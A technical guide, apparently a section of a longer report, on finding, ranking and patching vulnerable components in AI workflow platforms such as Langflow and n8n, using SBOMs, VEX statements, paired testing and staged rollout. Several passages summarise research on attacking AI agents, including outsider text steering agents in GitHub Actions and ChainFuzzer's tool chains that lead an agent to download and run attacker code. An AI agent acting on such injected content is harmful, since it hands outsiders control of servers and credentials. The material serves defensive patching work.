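A scanner that reads the HR entry above still wouldn't report the flaw, because the entry doesn't mention the package `langflow`. The administrator could add an identifier for the release the code came from, such as `pkg:pypi/langflow@1.7.3`. The scanner would then flag the HR flow even after the server reached version 1.8.0. But it would also flag the flow for every platform flaw fixed since 1.7.3, few of which would involve the stored code.

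CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, lets SBOM authors record pasted code as if it were a local fork of the original project. They should also list instances of a component separately if their details differ, and state when they don't know something. By those rules, HR's CSV Agent should have its own entry.

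The same guidance lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and someone could reasonably omit a saved flow because it looks like a data file. But CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the component isn't on the list. Anyone who applied that rule to the upgraded server would wrongly rule out the CSV Agent flaw.

#### Formats for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidelines for AI systems (2026) come closer to describing a flow. They recommend listing the system's components and describing how data moves between them, including any outside services. They also cover software "largely derived from" other software, which would fit A2. The guidelines are voluntary, and they don't explain how to divide a server with hundreds of flows into systems. A company could follow them by listing the whole server as one system and still not know which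 flow contained the component.

OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, an unfinished proposal from a software security nonprofit, includes a sample file for a finance agent that depends on a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The file lists both tools but has no hashes, so an administrator couldn't tell whether the interpreter's code was the fixed version. It also gives the agent and its tools the types "service" and "tool", which aren't on CycloneDX's list of component types, so software that checks files against the standard would probably reject it.

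CycloneDX 2.0 may help with tools that agents choose at run time. According to the CycloneDX project, it can record which tools an agent is allowed to call and what the agent has actually done. The project expected to release it in autumn 2026, with approval from Ecma International in December.

Inside one company, a database is probably more practical than any of these formats, because users can edit flows every day and each edit would require a new bill of materials. A standard format is more useful between companies. If A2 is on a subsidiary's server, the parent company could ask for a bill of materials listing each flow's components and their hashes. It could then find the flawed code in A2 without seeing the subsidiary's prompts or data.

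## Deciding which affected flows can be attacked

A search for affected flows can return more than their owners can fix in a week, and attackers may be unable to exploit some of them. For example, one CSV Agent flow might answer strangers' questions on the company website, while nobody has run another since its owner left. To decide which flows to fix first, the administrator has to separate four claims that people often merge when they call something vulnerable.

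### Four claims about a flow

| Claim | For a flow with the old CSV Agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The component is present | The saved flow contains the flawed code | Hashes and text of the stored code |
| The flawed code can run | The flow is in service, and the server runs stored code | Server settings, the flow's connections, run logs |
| An attacker can supply the input | A stranger can type into the chat box or write rows in the spreadsheet | Who can use the flow, and where its files come from |
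| An attack has an effect | The model writes the attacker's code, which reaches something of value on the server | A test on an isolated server; the server's permissions |

Each claim depends on the ones above it, but proving one doesn't prove the ones below it. If the administrator can disprove any claim, the flow is safe from this flaw until something changes.

Most scanners check only the first claim. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien et al., 2026) collected 75 cases in which someone had proposed updating a package in a popular open-source project because of a known flaw. Security experts spent about half an hour on each case and concluded that the flaw affected the project in only 22 (29%). In 38 cases the project couldn't reach the flawed code. OSV-Scanner, which matches package versions against a database, was right about 25 of the 75 cases and missed five of the 22 affected projects. A tool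 that never reported anything would have been right about 53. The share of affected projects could differ for ordinary alerts, since someone had thought each of these flaws worth acting on.

The third claim depends on how the owner built the flow. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code repositories, lets developers build workflows from shared "actions", much as Langflow users build flows from components. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 workflows that use AI actions for places where an outsider's text, such as a bug report, could steer the agent or a later script. Their program flagged 519 problems, and they confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496. Even if each was in a different workflow, fewer than 4% of the workflows had one, though the program may have missed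 some. Only 21 of the 1,033 shared actions they analysed had an explicit control over who could trigger them.

Input can also reach the flawed code through a model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) sorted 116 flaws in AI software and found 41 in which the attack has to pass through a language model. In 20 of those, software runs code or expressions that the model writes, as the CSV Agent does. For flaws like these, the administrator has to trace all the text the model reads, including text from other flows. Strangers can reach a private flow if a public flow passes their questions to it.

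### Recording the judgement in a VEX statement

A supplier can publish its judgement as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable note on whether a flaw affects a product. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), each statement covers one flaw and one or more products, and gives a single status of "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". An "affected" statement must recommend an action, and a "not affected" statement must explain why. The five standard reasons for "not affected" in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) match the four claims fairly well.

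| Claim that fails | Standard reason | Example with the CSV Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The component is present | `component_not_present` or `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The flow has no CSV Agent, or its owner removed the dangerous code |
| The flawed code can run | `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The server runs its own fixed copy instead of the stored code |
| An attacker can supply the input | `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The flow asks one fixed question about a file that only the firm's own software writes |
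| An attack has an effect | `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | A built-in sandbox contains whatever code the model writes |

CISA reserves the last reason for built-in protections that users can't turn off, so an optional sandbox wouldn't qualify.

One statement per product is too coarse for flows. If Langflow's maintainers declared version 1.8.0 "fixed", that would be true of the CSV Agent in the sidebar but not of HR's January flow on the same server. If they declared version 1.7.3 "affected", that would be true of the product, but many of its users have no flow with a CSV Agent.

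The format allows finer statements. CISA requires a separate statement for any subset of products with a different status, lets third parties write statements, and accepts identifiers that the author makes up. The firm could therefore treat each flow deployment as a product and write its own statements, which Langflow's maintainers couldn't do because they don't know what flows the firm has. These two simplified examples leave out the author and dates:

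```
vulnerability: CVE-2026-27966
product:       example-firm/main-server/flow-hr/8c1f...
status:        affected
action:        update the CSV Agent and redeploy the flow

vulnerability: CVE-2026-27966
product:       example-firm/second-server/flow-budget/8c1f...
status:        not_affected
justification: vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path
notes:         server runs its own copy; recheck if settings change
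```

The matching hashes show that both flows contain the same code, but only one server runs it. CISA gives a similar example of a "not affected" product, in which an unpatched program remains on a machine only so that the owner can roll back to it.

The second statement is true only while the server keeps its current settings. Editing the component would change the hash, showing that the statement is out of date, but changing a server setting or sharing the flow through a public link would leave the hash the same. The firm should recheck its statements after any of these changes.

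In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev (2026) proposes generating statements about whether a component is affected partly from records of how the software runs. A component counts as "affected" only if it meets every condition for an attack, and as "not affected" if it fails any of them. Treating missing evidence as a failed condition would be risky, because records can miss flows that seldom run. Those flows would be better labelled "under investigation" until someone had checked them.

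AI agents can help with the checking. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 judged 89% of cases correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 88%, at about $1.08 and $0.60 per case. They identified the right reason in 78% and 76% of cases. GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the affected projects, compared with 12% for Opus. An administrator might well prefer Opus's mistakes, because a false alarm takes an owner an afternoon to check, while a missed flow stays open to attack. Both models worked from source code and settings in a repository, which may not match how people deploy the software. To judge a flow, an agent would also need information about who can open it and who supplies its files.

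### n8n's form flaw

n8n's advisory for CVE-2026-21858 is unusual because it describes affected flows as well as affected versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-21858 Detail* (2026), published on 7 January, lists versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0. The flaw could let a stranger read files on the server, and perhaps do more, depending on its configuration.

According to n8n, a server was exposed only if it had an active flow with both a form trigger, which starts the flow when someone submits a form, and a form ending that returned a binary file, such as an image. These conditions correspond closely to the four claims. The version number showed that the flawed code was present, and the flow had to be active for that code to run. The form let a visitor supply the input, and the returned file let the visitor receive the stolen data.

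n8n also supplied a workflow that administrators could run to scan their own servers for the pair. Saved n8n flows list their components, settings and connections, which makes this kind of scan possible. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of n8n flows, cautions that such checks can still misclassify custom components and incomplete templates. Its researchers reported the connections they couldn't resolve instead of guessing, and a security scan should do the same.

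The pair may have been too narrow a test. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) argues that any n8n form could be vulnerable if the attacker could get a file's contents back some other way, such as through a chatbot with permission to read files. n8n's scan would miss a flow like that. But King's employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, found no exploitable setup among its customers, even on vulnerable versions, and King advised busy teams that the update probably shouldn't be their top priority. King's internet searches found about 70,000 n8n servers, of which only 76 had n8n's chat component. That count covers only one way of getting a file back, and a security company's customers may be more careful than most.

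The fix was in the n8n server, so upgrading protected every flow. If a scan found no flows that could be attacked, the upgrade could wait until the following week, but it was still needed because any user could build such a flow the next day.

n8n had released the fix on 18 November 2025, 50 days before the public disclosure. It explained that it wanted customers to have time to update and that earlier disclosure would probably have led to widespread attacks. The delay probably did protect people who install every update. People who upgrade only for security reasons had no reason to do so until January, and they couldn't check their forms either. Meanwhile, an attacker could have studied the code changes, which n8n links to from its release notes.

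n8n disclosed another form flaw in February 2026. OSV's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026) gives it base scores of 9.0 and 9.5, both "critical", but n8n rated it only "high" because few flows would meet the conditions. The form had to repeat a visitor's answer and contain a stray character that designers have no practical reason to add. Taking over the server also required a second flaw.

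The lower rating makes sense for a typical customer, but an administrator who finds such a form should ignore that rating because the unlikely condition has been met. Requiring a second flaw is also weak protection, since a researcher may find one next month. Even so, when an attack would need another flaw, CISA's definition lets authors write that an adversary can't control the vulnerable code.

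### Testing whether an attack has an effect

Ji and colleagues' study of 52 known flaws deals mainly with the fourth claim. The researchers found 51 effects using inputs they had built to trigger the flaws, so the results don't show that 51 of 52 attacks would succeed against an ordinary flow.

An effect that never reaches the model can still be serious. In one test, a flaw in a phone-control tool made an agent save a screenshot outside the permitted folder, and the tool's result didn't show this. When an effect does reach the model, it can spread secrets further. A flaw in Requests, a common Python library for contacting websites, caused it to send a login credential to the wrong service, and the credential then appeared in the agent's next request to its model.

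The researchers found these two cases with their tool, OSCAR, which runs the same task with the flawed and fixed versions of a package and keeps everything else the same. If a forbidden file read happens only with the flawed version, the flaw probably caused it. OSCAR also checks that the difference matches what the patch was meant to change, because two versions can differ in unrelated ways.

Ji and colleagues tested OSCAR on 50 new cases, 28 with an effect and 22 without. It classified 48 correctly (96%), and for 24 of the 28 with an effect, it also worked out how far the effect travelled towards the model. A simpler method, which checked only whether the flawed code was reachable, found all 28 effects but also flagged 16 of the 22 cases without one. In nine of those 16, the task reached the code without meeting the conditions that trigger the flaw. In the other seven, some of the faulty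 behaviour occurred but did no harm.

The team then examined five agent programs whose packages had 303 known flaws between them. They found 25 instances in which normal use could reach the flawed code, and OSCAR detected an effect in nine. The researchers confirmed all nine by hand. The nine instances involved only five different flaws because several programs used the same packages. OSCAR didn't have enough evidence to classify some of the other 16, so more than nine may have had an effect.

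A negative result applies only to the task and input tested. OSCAR also missed one effect because it couldn't connect a change in an outside system to the tool that caused it. Paired runs need a fixed version, so they can't be used until a patch exists.

An administrator can use this idea without the tool. For the CSV Agent, the administrator would put two copies of HR's flow on an isolated test server, update the component in one, and send both the same harmless question. If only the old copy runs code that the model wrote, this confirms that the flaw can be triggered in that flow and that the update removes it.

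### Flaws that appear when tools are combined

Checking components one at a time can miss an attack that uses several. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, including Langflow, for flaws that arise when an agent passes data between tools. In the paper's example, a user asks for a bug fix, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the agent's computer.

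ChainFuzzer starts with tools that can do serious harm, such as those that run commands or query a database, and works backwards to the tools that could supply their input. It then writes requests that lead the agent through each chain and checks whether its test input triggers the dangerous step. It reproduced 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications tested, and 302 of the flaws (83%) needed more than one tool.

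The harmful input came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. The 140 are weaker evidence of real danger because ChainFuzzer also wrote the user's request, which an attacker who controls only a web page can't do. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs before ChainFuzzer refined its requests and 95% afterward. Wu and colleagues note that network rules, sandboxes and missing credentials can stop a chain from working, so the results may differ on another server.

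Flows can form chains like this without calling each other. Suppose Marketing's flow saves answers from a public web form in a spreadsheet, and Finance's CSV Agent reads that spreadsheet every night. A stranger can then write text that the CSV Agent reads, even though strangers can't open Finance's flow. A dependency graph that records only components, calls and copies doesn't show this connection. The administrator therefore needs to know who can write to the files a flow reads, as well as who can open the flow.

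### Which flow to fix first

Few administrators have time to test every flow before deciding where to start. Four questions give a rough order:

- Public access: can someone use the flow without signing in, whether directly, through a web page or through another flow?
- Untrusted input: does the flow read text or files that outsiders can write?
- Credentials: which passwords, keys and accounts could an attacker use through the flaw?
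- Possible damage: what could the attacker read, change or shut down?

The answers sort the flows into three groups.

1. Fix first: public flows that could expose valuable credentials or cause serious damage.
2. Fix second: private flows that read untrusted input and could do the same harm, and public flows with little to lose.
3. Fix third: all other affected flows, including those whose flawed code the server doesn't run.

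A question that nobody can answer should count as a "yes". Public flows come first because a stranger can attack one immediately and keep trying, while someone who plants text in a file has to wait for the flow to read it. A public flow that holds little of value still belongs in the second group, because an intruder can use almost any server to mine cryptocurrency. This order is based on judgement rather than measured risk.

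Here is the rule applied to three flows that run the old CSV Agent on the firm's main server:

| | Customer support | HR | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Yes, through the company website | No | No |
| Untrusted input | Questions from strangers | Spreadsheets from recruitment agencies | None; the firm's accounting software writes the file |
| Credentials | Those stored on the main server | The same | The same |
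| Possible damage | Takeover of the main server | The same | The same |
| Order | First | Second | Third |

Finance's flow comes last even though it may handle the most sensitive data. All three flows share a server, so an attacker who got in through the customer support flow could also reach Finance's data. Fixing the support flow first therefore protects Finance more than fixing Finance's own flow would. When a flaw can take over the server, the credentials an attacker could reach and the damage they could do mainly help to rank one server against another. The support flow would drop to the second group if the firm moved it to an isolated server with no valuable credentials or data. Finance's flow would move up to join HR's if it started reading Marketing's spreadsheet of web-form answers.

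## Updating, testing and redeploying the flows

Once the firm has decided to start with the customer support flow, someone has to update it to use the fixed CSV Agent. The six steps are upgrading the server, updating the component instances, testing the flow, publishing it, dealing with runs that began on the old code, and checking the result. If people stop early, the flow can look repaired in the editor while customers still use the old code.

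### Upgrading the server

Langflow advises administrators to export each project as a backup, then test the flows on a separate installation. Once the flows work, administrators upgrade the main server and move over any flows they changed during testing.

This order is good for reliability, but it leaves the main server on the old version during the tests, which exposes every user if the flaw is in the platform. A reasonable compromise is to test the most important flows for a day, upgrade the main server, and let owners work through their own flows afterwards.

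After importing a repaired flow back into the main server, the administrator should check that it has replaced the old one. If the import creates a second flow with a new ID, the company's website will keep calling the old flow.

Backups of the old flows still contain the flaw. Langflow's editor has an option to create a backup flow before it updates a component, which presumably leaves a working copy of the old CSV Agent on the same server. An exported file with the CVE number in its name is safer, because nobody can run it by accident.

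An upgrade can also stop flows unrelated to the flaw. According to n8n's *v3.0 breaking changes*, a published flow that uses a removed component doesn't activate when version 3.0 starts, so its scheduled jobs stop. A migration report in n8n's settings lists these flows, and an administrator should read it before upgrading.

### Checking a flow with `lfx upgrade`

On Langflow, the next step is to replace the old code in each component instance. An owner can do this in the editor, but `lfx upgrade`, the command that helped fill the registry, suits an administrator with many exported flows. The command compares each instance with the index bundled with that release of LFX and gives it one of four labels. In the table, a port is where a connection joins a component, and a field is a setting.

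| Label | Meaning | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The component matches the index | Nothing, if the index contains the fix |
| SAFE | The code has changed, but the ports and fields that the flow uses still fit | Apply the update and test the flow |
| BREAKING | The new version lacks a port or field that the flow relies on | Repair the connection or setting by hand |
| BLOCKED | This installation of LFX doesn't have the component | Install the missing package or replace the component |

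Langflow classifies a change as SAFE if, for example, an output that used to send only messages can now also send data. A change is BREAKING if an input stops accepting data and the flow sends data to that input.

With no options, the command only reports. Adding `--write` applies every SAFE update and overwrites the file. Adding `--strict` makes the command fail if any SAFE updates have not been applied, so a team can use it as an automatic check after `--write`.

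LFX can also check a flow as it starts. The option `--upgrade-flow=check` reports problems and stops if any component is BLOCKED. It doesn't update anything, so a flow whose flawed component is labelled SAFE apparently still starts with the old code. With `--upgrade-flow=safe`, LFX applies the SAFE updates in memory and then runs the flow. This deploys a fix quickly, but the file on disk keeps the old code, so the next person who starts the flow without the option will run the flawed code again.

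HR's January flow would probably be a BREAKING case, because its model still connects to the old `llm` input. If so, `--write` would leave the CSV Agent unchanged, and someone would have to update the component and reconnect the model by hand. Langflow's documentation doesn't make clear whether a BREAKING component stops a run in either start-up mode, or whether it causes `--strict` to fail. A script that processes hundreds of flows should therefore search the output for "BREAKING" rather than rely on the command failing.

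The administrator should run the command with the same minor version of LFX (for example, 1.13) and the same component packages as the server. A plain installation of LFX contains only the engine, so it would label many working components BLOCKED.

If the updated CSV Agent doesn't start with its dangerous setting off, the owner has to decide whether to replace it. If HR asks the same five questions every month, ordinary components that filter and add up the table could do the job. If HR turns the setting back on instead, the firm shouldn't count the flow as fixed.

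### Testing a flow whose answers vary

A new version labeled SAFE could still round numbers differently or give the model different instructions without breaking any connections.

In the n8n forum thread *typeVersion lag across 30+ nodes before go-live*, Benedetti describes a booking system of 23 flows with more than 30 outdated components. One was an IF component that separated people from bots, and the new version structured its settings completely differently. Benedetti warned that a mistake in moving the settings would let every submission through without causing an error. Another user advised leaving working components alone until after the launch. Benedetti updated the IF component and one other, tested that the bot check still routed submissions correctly, and left the rest unchanged.

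A useful test sends the flow input with a known correct result. Testing only that the flow runs would have missed the mistake Benedetti feared. For HR, the owner could make a spreadsheet of ten invented employees and write down the answers to a dozen questions about it. The tests should include an empty file and a question that the spreadsheet can't answer. The model may word its answer differently each time, so if four of the ten employees joined in 2025, the test should look for the number four rather than an exact sentence.

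Test runs should use test accounts, or a flow that emails staff will email them during every test. The owner should also run the old and new copies with the same model on the same day, so that a change in the model isn't mistaken for a change in the component. The old copy should run only on an isolated server.

#### How many runs are enough

Because a model can answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, one pass per question doesn't prove much. Suppose the updated flow gets a question wrong with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is:

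(1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the flow is wrong | Chance that 1 run passes | Chance that 10 runs all pass | Chance that 30 runs all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 2% of the time | 98% | 82% | 55% |

Thirty runs will almost always reveal a fault that affects one answer in ten, but will miss a 2% fault more than half the time. An owner can test a question 30 times if the answer affects someone's pay, and perhaps three times if it is about the office picnic. Steps that don't involve a model, such as Benedetti's bot check, need only one run per case.

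The old flow was probably wrong sometimes too, so the owner needs its score for comparison. If the old flow passes 19 of 20 runs and the new one passes 17, the difference could easily be chance, and the owner should run more tests before blaming the update.

#### Limited rollout

Tests can't cover every question customers will ask, so many teams first send a small share of real requests to a new version. Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, supports this, and the example in its *Roll out and pin Workflows* starts at 5%.

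A limited rollout of a security fix protects against a broken update much better than against an attacker. If the platform sends 5% of new runs to the fixed version at random, an attacker has a 95% chance of reaching the old version on the first attempt. Even when 95% of runs use the fixed version, the attacker needs only 20 attempts on average to reach the old one. The rollout should therefore last hours rather than weeks, and the flow counts as affected until the old version takes no requests. Starting with one department works better than a random share if outsiders can't reach that department's old copy while the other departments wait for the fix.

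#### Rollback

If the new flow gives bad answers, the owner's first instinct will be to restore the old one, which brings back the flaw. Langflow has let users save and restore versions of a flow since version 1.9 (Langflow, 2026). A version saved in January presumably contains the CSV Agent as it was in January, so restoring it could undo the fix with one click.

n8n keeps component code on the server, so restoring an earlier flow is harmless unless that flow uses a component version the maintainers never fixed. Downgrading the server would bring back the flaw.

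Before publishing, the owner should prepare a safe fallback, such as the updated flow with the CSV Agent removed, which answers simple questions and passes the rest to a person. If there is no time to build that, taking the flow out of service is better than reverting to the January version.

### Why B comes before E, F and G

In the earlier example of eight flows, A, B, C, D and the exported copy A2 contain the flawed component, E and F call B, and the agent G uses F as a tool. If E's owner retests E on the first day, the test passes because E is still calling the old B. A week later, B's owner publishes the fixed version, which returns a sentence instead of a number, and E stops working even though it passed its test.

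B therefore has to change first. E and F come next, then G, whose results depend on F.

| Flow | What has to happen | When work can start |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | Update, test and publish | Immediately |
| B | Update, test and publish | Immediately |
| E, F | Retest with the fixed B | When B passes its own tests |
| G | Retest with F and the fixed B | When F passes |
| A2 | Update, test and publish on the other server | As soon as its owner hears about the flaw |

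The order applies only along the chain of calls. If A is open to the public and B isn't, A should still come first. The parent company should send the subsidiary the instructions and test cases, not the repaired A, because the subsidiary may have changed A2, its copy of A, since importing it.

On n8n, a flow can call only published flows. In *How to invoke sub- workflow in project without publishing it?*, a forum user points out that this makes it hard to test a fix from end to end, since publishing it also changes what live callers use. The way around this is to copy B, E, F and G to a test server and publish the fixed B there.

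Temporal lets developers do this on the live system, and its *Sunset and garbage collection* shows how to start a test run on a chosen version while everyone else's runs go to the current one. Orkes offers a similar engine, and its *Versioning workflows* recommends the same kind of trial run after tests with simulated results. Teams then deliberately move callers and schedules to the new version. On a system like that, if E's settings name B's old version, publishing B isn't enough, and E needs to be edited as well as retested.

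Waiting for E, F and G to pass their tests also delays the fix to B. If strangers can reach B and could use the flaw to take over the server, B's owner should publish the fix as soon as B's own tests pass and warn the owners of E, F and G that their flows may fail. If B is private and low on the list, the fix can wait a few days for the other flows to pass.

### Publishing the update

An updated flow may still be only a draft, as it is after an owner presses elastic.io's "Update All Components" button. *Update all components in flow* explains that the button also doesn't move a flow from first-generation CSV, REST API and Salesforce components to the second generation, because elastic.io treats the two generations as different components. If a fix existed only in the second generation, an owner could press the button, publish the draft and still have the flaw.

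n8n used to work differently. In version 1, saving an active flow changed the live one immediately, n8n explains. Version 2.0 introduced a separate Publish button. n8n's *Save and publish workflows* describes how the editor saves changes to a draft within seconds, while requests from outside run the version that the owner last published. An owner who learned n8n before the change may believe that a saved fix is live.

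The difference is easy to miss because the editor displays the new flow. Toback's n8n forum post, *Nested subworkflow getting cached in self-hosted workflow*, describes a code change that appeared in the editor but not in the results of a run. Someone replied by pointing to the new publishing step.

Publishing can also partly fail. A flow may have several triggers, the components that start it, for example when a form arrives or at a set time. If n8n can't activate one of them, it marks the flow as partly published and keeps the other triggers running, and the owner has to publish again to retry. Where a company requires reviews, n8n also blocks publishing while a review is open, so a fix can be delayed if the reviewer is away.

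An administrator with 40 repaired n8n flows can't publish them all with one built-in command. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* explains that the developers left out the `--all` option so that people wouldn't publish unfinished work by accident. A script can instead run `publish:workflow` once for each flow on the approved list, which is also safer. In *Warning messages when calling n8n publish:workflow*, a user reports that the command warned that changes needed a restart, but the next run in the user's test already used the new version. Because the warning didn't match what happened, the administrator should check a real run after publishing.

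Langflow users who keep flows as files also have to move a file to the server after `lfx upgrade --write` repairs it. The toolkit that came with version 1.9 moves flows between a developer's computer and a server.

### Runs that began before the fix

A chat with HR's spreadsheet assistant takes seconds, so runs that started before a fix will have finished before anyone looks for them. Flows that wait for people can stay open much longer. For example, an n8n flow might draft a reply to a job applicant and give a manager seven days to approve it. If the owner publishes a fix on Monday, a run that started on Sunday may still be open that Saturday.

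According to n8n's *Wait*, when a run pauses for at least 65 seconds, n8n saves its data to the database and reloads it when the run resumes. *Wait* doesn't specify which version of the flow the resumed run follows. It is probably the old one, because n8n can also retry a failed run with the flow as it was during that run. An owner can find out by publishing a harmless change while a test run is waiting.

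n8n's *View all executions* explains how to list running and waiting runs, which is how an owner would find the ones left over. It also describes two ways to retry a failed run. "Retry with original workflow" uses the old flow, so a colleague could bring back an old component version weeks after the fix. "Retry with currently saved workflow" uses the new one, but only for steps that haven't finished. If an attacker influenced the result of a finished step, the retry still uses that result, and it would be safer to start again from clean input.

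When an owner deletes an affected flow, n8n deletes its run history too. Owners who at all suspect an attack should export that history first.

#### Pinned and moving runs in Temporal

In Temporal, developers write their workflows in code, and programs called workers run that code. Temporal saves each run's progress so that it can continue after a crash, and Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* notes that runs can last for days, weeks or even years. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, developers explicitly choose between pinned runs, which finish on the version of the code where they started, and auto-upgrade runs, which move to the new version during the rollout.

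Pinning prevents a code change from breaking a run that is already under way. To continue a run, Temporal replays the run's recorded history through the code, and if the new code would have taken different steps, the run stops with an error. Temporal gives the example of a research agent stopped halfway by a code change. Resetting the agent to an earlier point discards the results of language model calls that the company has already paid for.

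Pinning keeps old runs on the flawed code after a security fix until someone moves them. Temporal suggests pinning AI agents and chatbots that run for weeks, and upgrading them when a long run closes and continues as a new one. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* shows how the code can check for a newer version at these points. A fix would then wait until the run next continues as a new one, which could be too long if attackers are already using the flaw.

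Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* gives a procedure for faulty versions that a security team could adapt:

1. Stop sending new runs to the faulty version.
2. List the runs that are still on it.
3. Move each run to a good version. If it can safely repeat its work, reset it to the start; if it can't, use a version that can continue from its recorded history. A simple run can end and start again.
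4. Repeat the search, because Temporal's index can lag behind and miss some runs.
5. When Temporal reports the version as "drained", meaning that all its pinned runs have closed, shut down its workers.

Two details of the procedure need changing for security fixes. It was written for cases where a new version fails, so its advice is to return to the previous version, which after a security fix is the one with the flaw. Many of its example searches also find only runs that have reported problems. A run with a security flaw may work perfectly, so the search has to include every open run on the old version.

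Some agent platforms offer less control. Ema, whose customers build what it calls AI Employees, finishes every run on the version it started with, even if the run spends days waiting for a person. If a change must reach those runs, Ema says the owner may have to wait for them to finish. Ema records the version each run used, so the owner can see when the last old run ended.

### Checking the result

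The last check should follow the same route as a customer's request, because a test in the editor could run the draft instead of the live flow. For the support flow, that means asking a question on the company website and confirming from the logs which code ran. If the logs don't record the code's hash, the administrator can export the flow from the live server and hash the CSV Agent's code in the export.

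Langflow 1.13 can also keep an audit log of who changed which flow and when, if the administrator turns it on. The log helps confirm that HR updated its flow, but it doesn't rule out that someone later imported an old copy, so the administrator should repeat the search for affected flows before closing the case.

### How long one flow takes

Suppose a fix comes out today and the people responsible for one flow do everything in order. The administrator takes two days to upgrade the server. The owner, who has other work, takes 14 days to get to the flow. Testing takes three days, publishing takes one because a colleague has to approve it, and the longest old run needs another seven to finish:

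2 + 14 + 3 + 1 + 7 = 27 days

For the first 20 days, new requests can reach the flawed code. In the final week, only unfinished runs use it, but one of them could still read text from an attacker, such as an email reply.

Some of these stages can overlap. The administrator can contact the owner on the first day, during the server upgrade. Someone can also update and test a copy on a separate server before the owner is free, so that the owner only has to review the results. Publishing has to wait for the tests, and the seven days can't start until the updated flow is published, because the old flow keeps starting new runs until then. The owner can shorten the seven days by moving or ending the old flow's runs.

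| Plan | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage waits for the one before | 2 + 14 + 3 + 1 + 7 | 27 |
| The owner hears on the first day | 14 + 3 + 1 + 7 | 25 |
| Someone also tests a copy while the owner is busy | 14 + 1 + 7 | 22 |
| The owner also moves or ends old runs on publishing | 14 + 1 | 15 |

In the last three plans, a faster server upgrade saves no time because everyone is waiting for the owner. If a deputy who can approve the change is available by the time the upgrade and tests finish on day five, the flow can be live on day six.

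A group of flows takes as long as its slowest member. If B is tested first, then E and F together, then G, and each stage takes three days, the chain takes nine days instead of three. Testing the whole chain together on one server could save most of that time, although a failure would be harder to trace.

### When the first fix is incomplete

Even 15 days can be too slow, because the first fix may need to be followed by others. On 29 April 2026, n8n disclosed CVE-2026-42232, a flaw in its XML component, which converts data to and from a common text format. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42232* (2026) describes it as prototype pollution. Many JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared parent, or prototype, so an attacker who can change the parent can affect unrelated parts of the program. Someone with permission to create or edit flows could combine the flaw with other components to run code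 on the server.

Fifteen days later, n8n disclosed that the same kind of user could get around the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44791* (2026) records the bypass as a separate flaw with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* (2026) warned that systems with the first fix might still be vulnerable. The bypass was the third flaw disclosed in this component in about seven weeks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33696* (2026) covers the first, another prototype pollution flaw from March, for which n8n had suggested turning off the XML component as a temporary measure.

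n8n's fixes were in the server's code, so administrators had to upgrade again but owners probably didn't have to edit their flows. On Langflow, with stored code, two such fixes would mean updating every affected flow twice. Under the 27-day plan, the second fix would arrive on day 15, one day before the owner first opened the flow. An owner who had been quicker would have to start again.

The second round should take much less work if the team kept what it made in the first. The administrator adds the first fix to the list of flawed versions and repeats the search, which finds both the flows that have that fix and those nobody has updated. Flows marked "fixed" go back to "affected". Owners already have test cases with known answers, and the script that published the approved flows needs only a new list of flows. If the rollback version contains the first fix, it needs replacing too.

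In a second round of patching, the version check has to compare each server with the fixed release for its own release line, because n8n maintains several lines at once. The first fix was in 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1, and the second was in 1.123.43, 2.20.7 and 2.22.1. A minimum of 2.18.1 would accept servers that are open to the bypass. Raising it to 2.20.7 would still let through 2.21.0, which lacks the second fix.

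MITRE's *CVE-2026-44791* (2026), the official record of the second flaw, is dated 23 June, 40 days after n8n's advisory. A company that waited for that record would probably have spent those weeks believing that its April upgrade had solved the problem, so administrators should follow the maintainers' own advisories for as long as they use the component.

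## Choosing between automatic and delayed updates

After two rounds of fixes to the same component, an administrator may well want the server to install new releases automatically, which would have delivered both n8n fixes without anyone reading an advisory. But automatic updates can also install malware released by anyone who can publish under a package's name. In March 2026, attackers used this method to send malware to people who requested the newest version of a popular AI library.

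### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call language models from many providers, and many AI tools depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. The attackers had bypassed the project's normal release process, and the project's source code on GitHub was clean.

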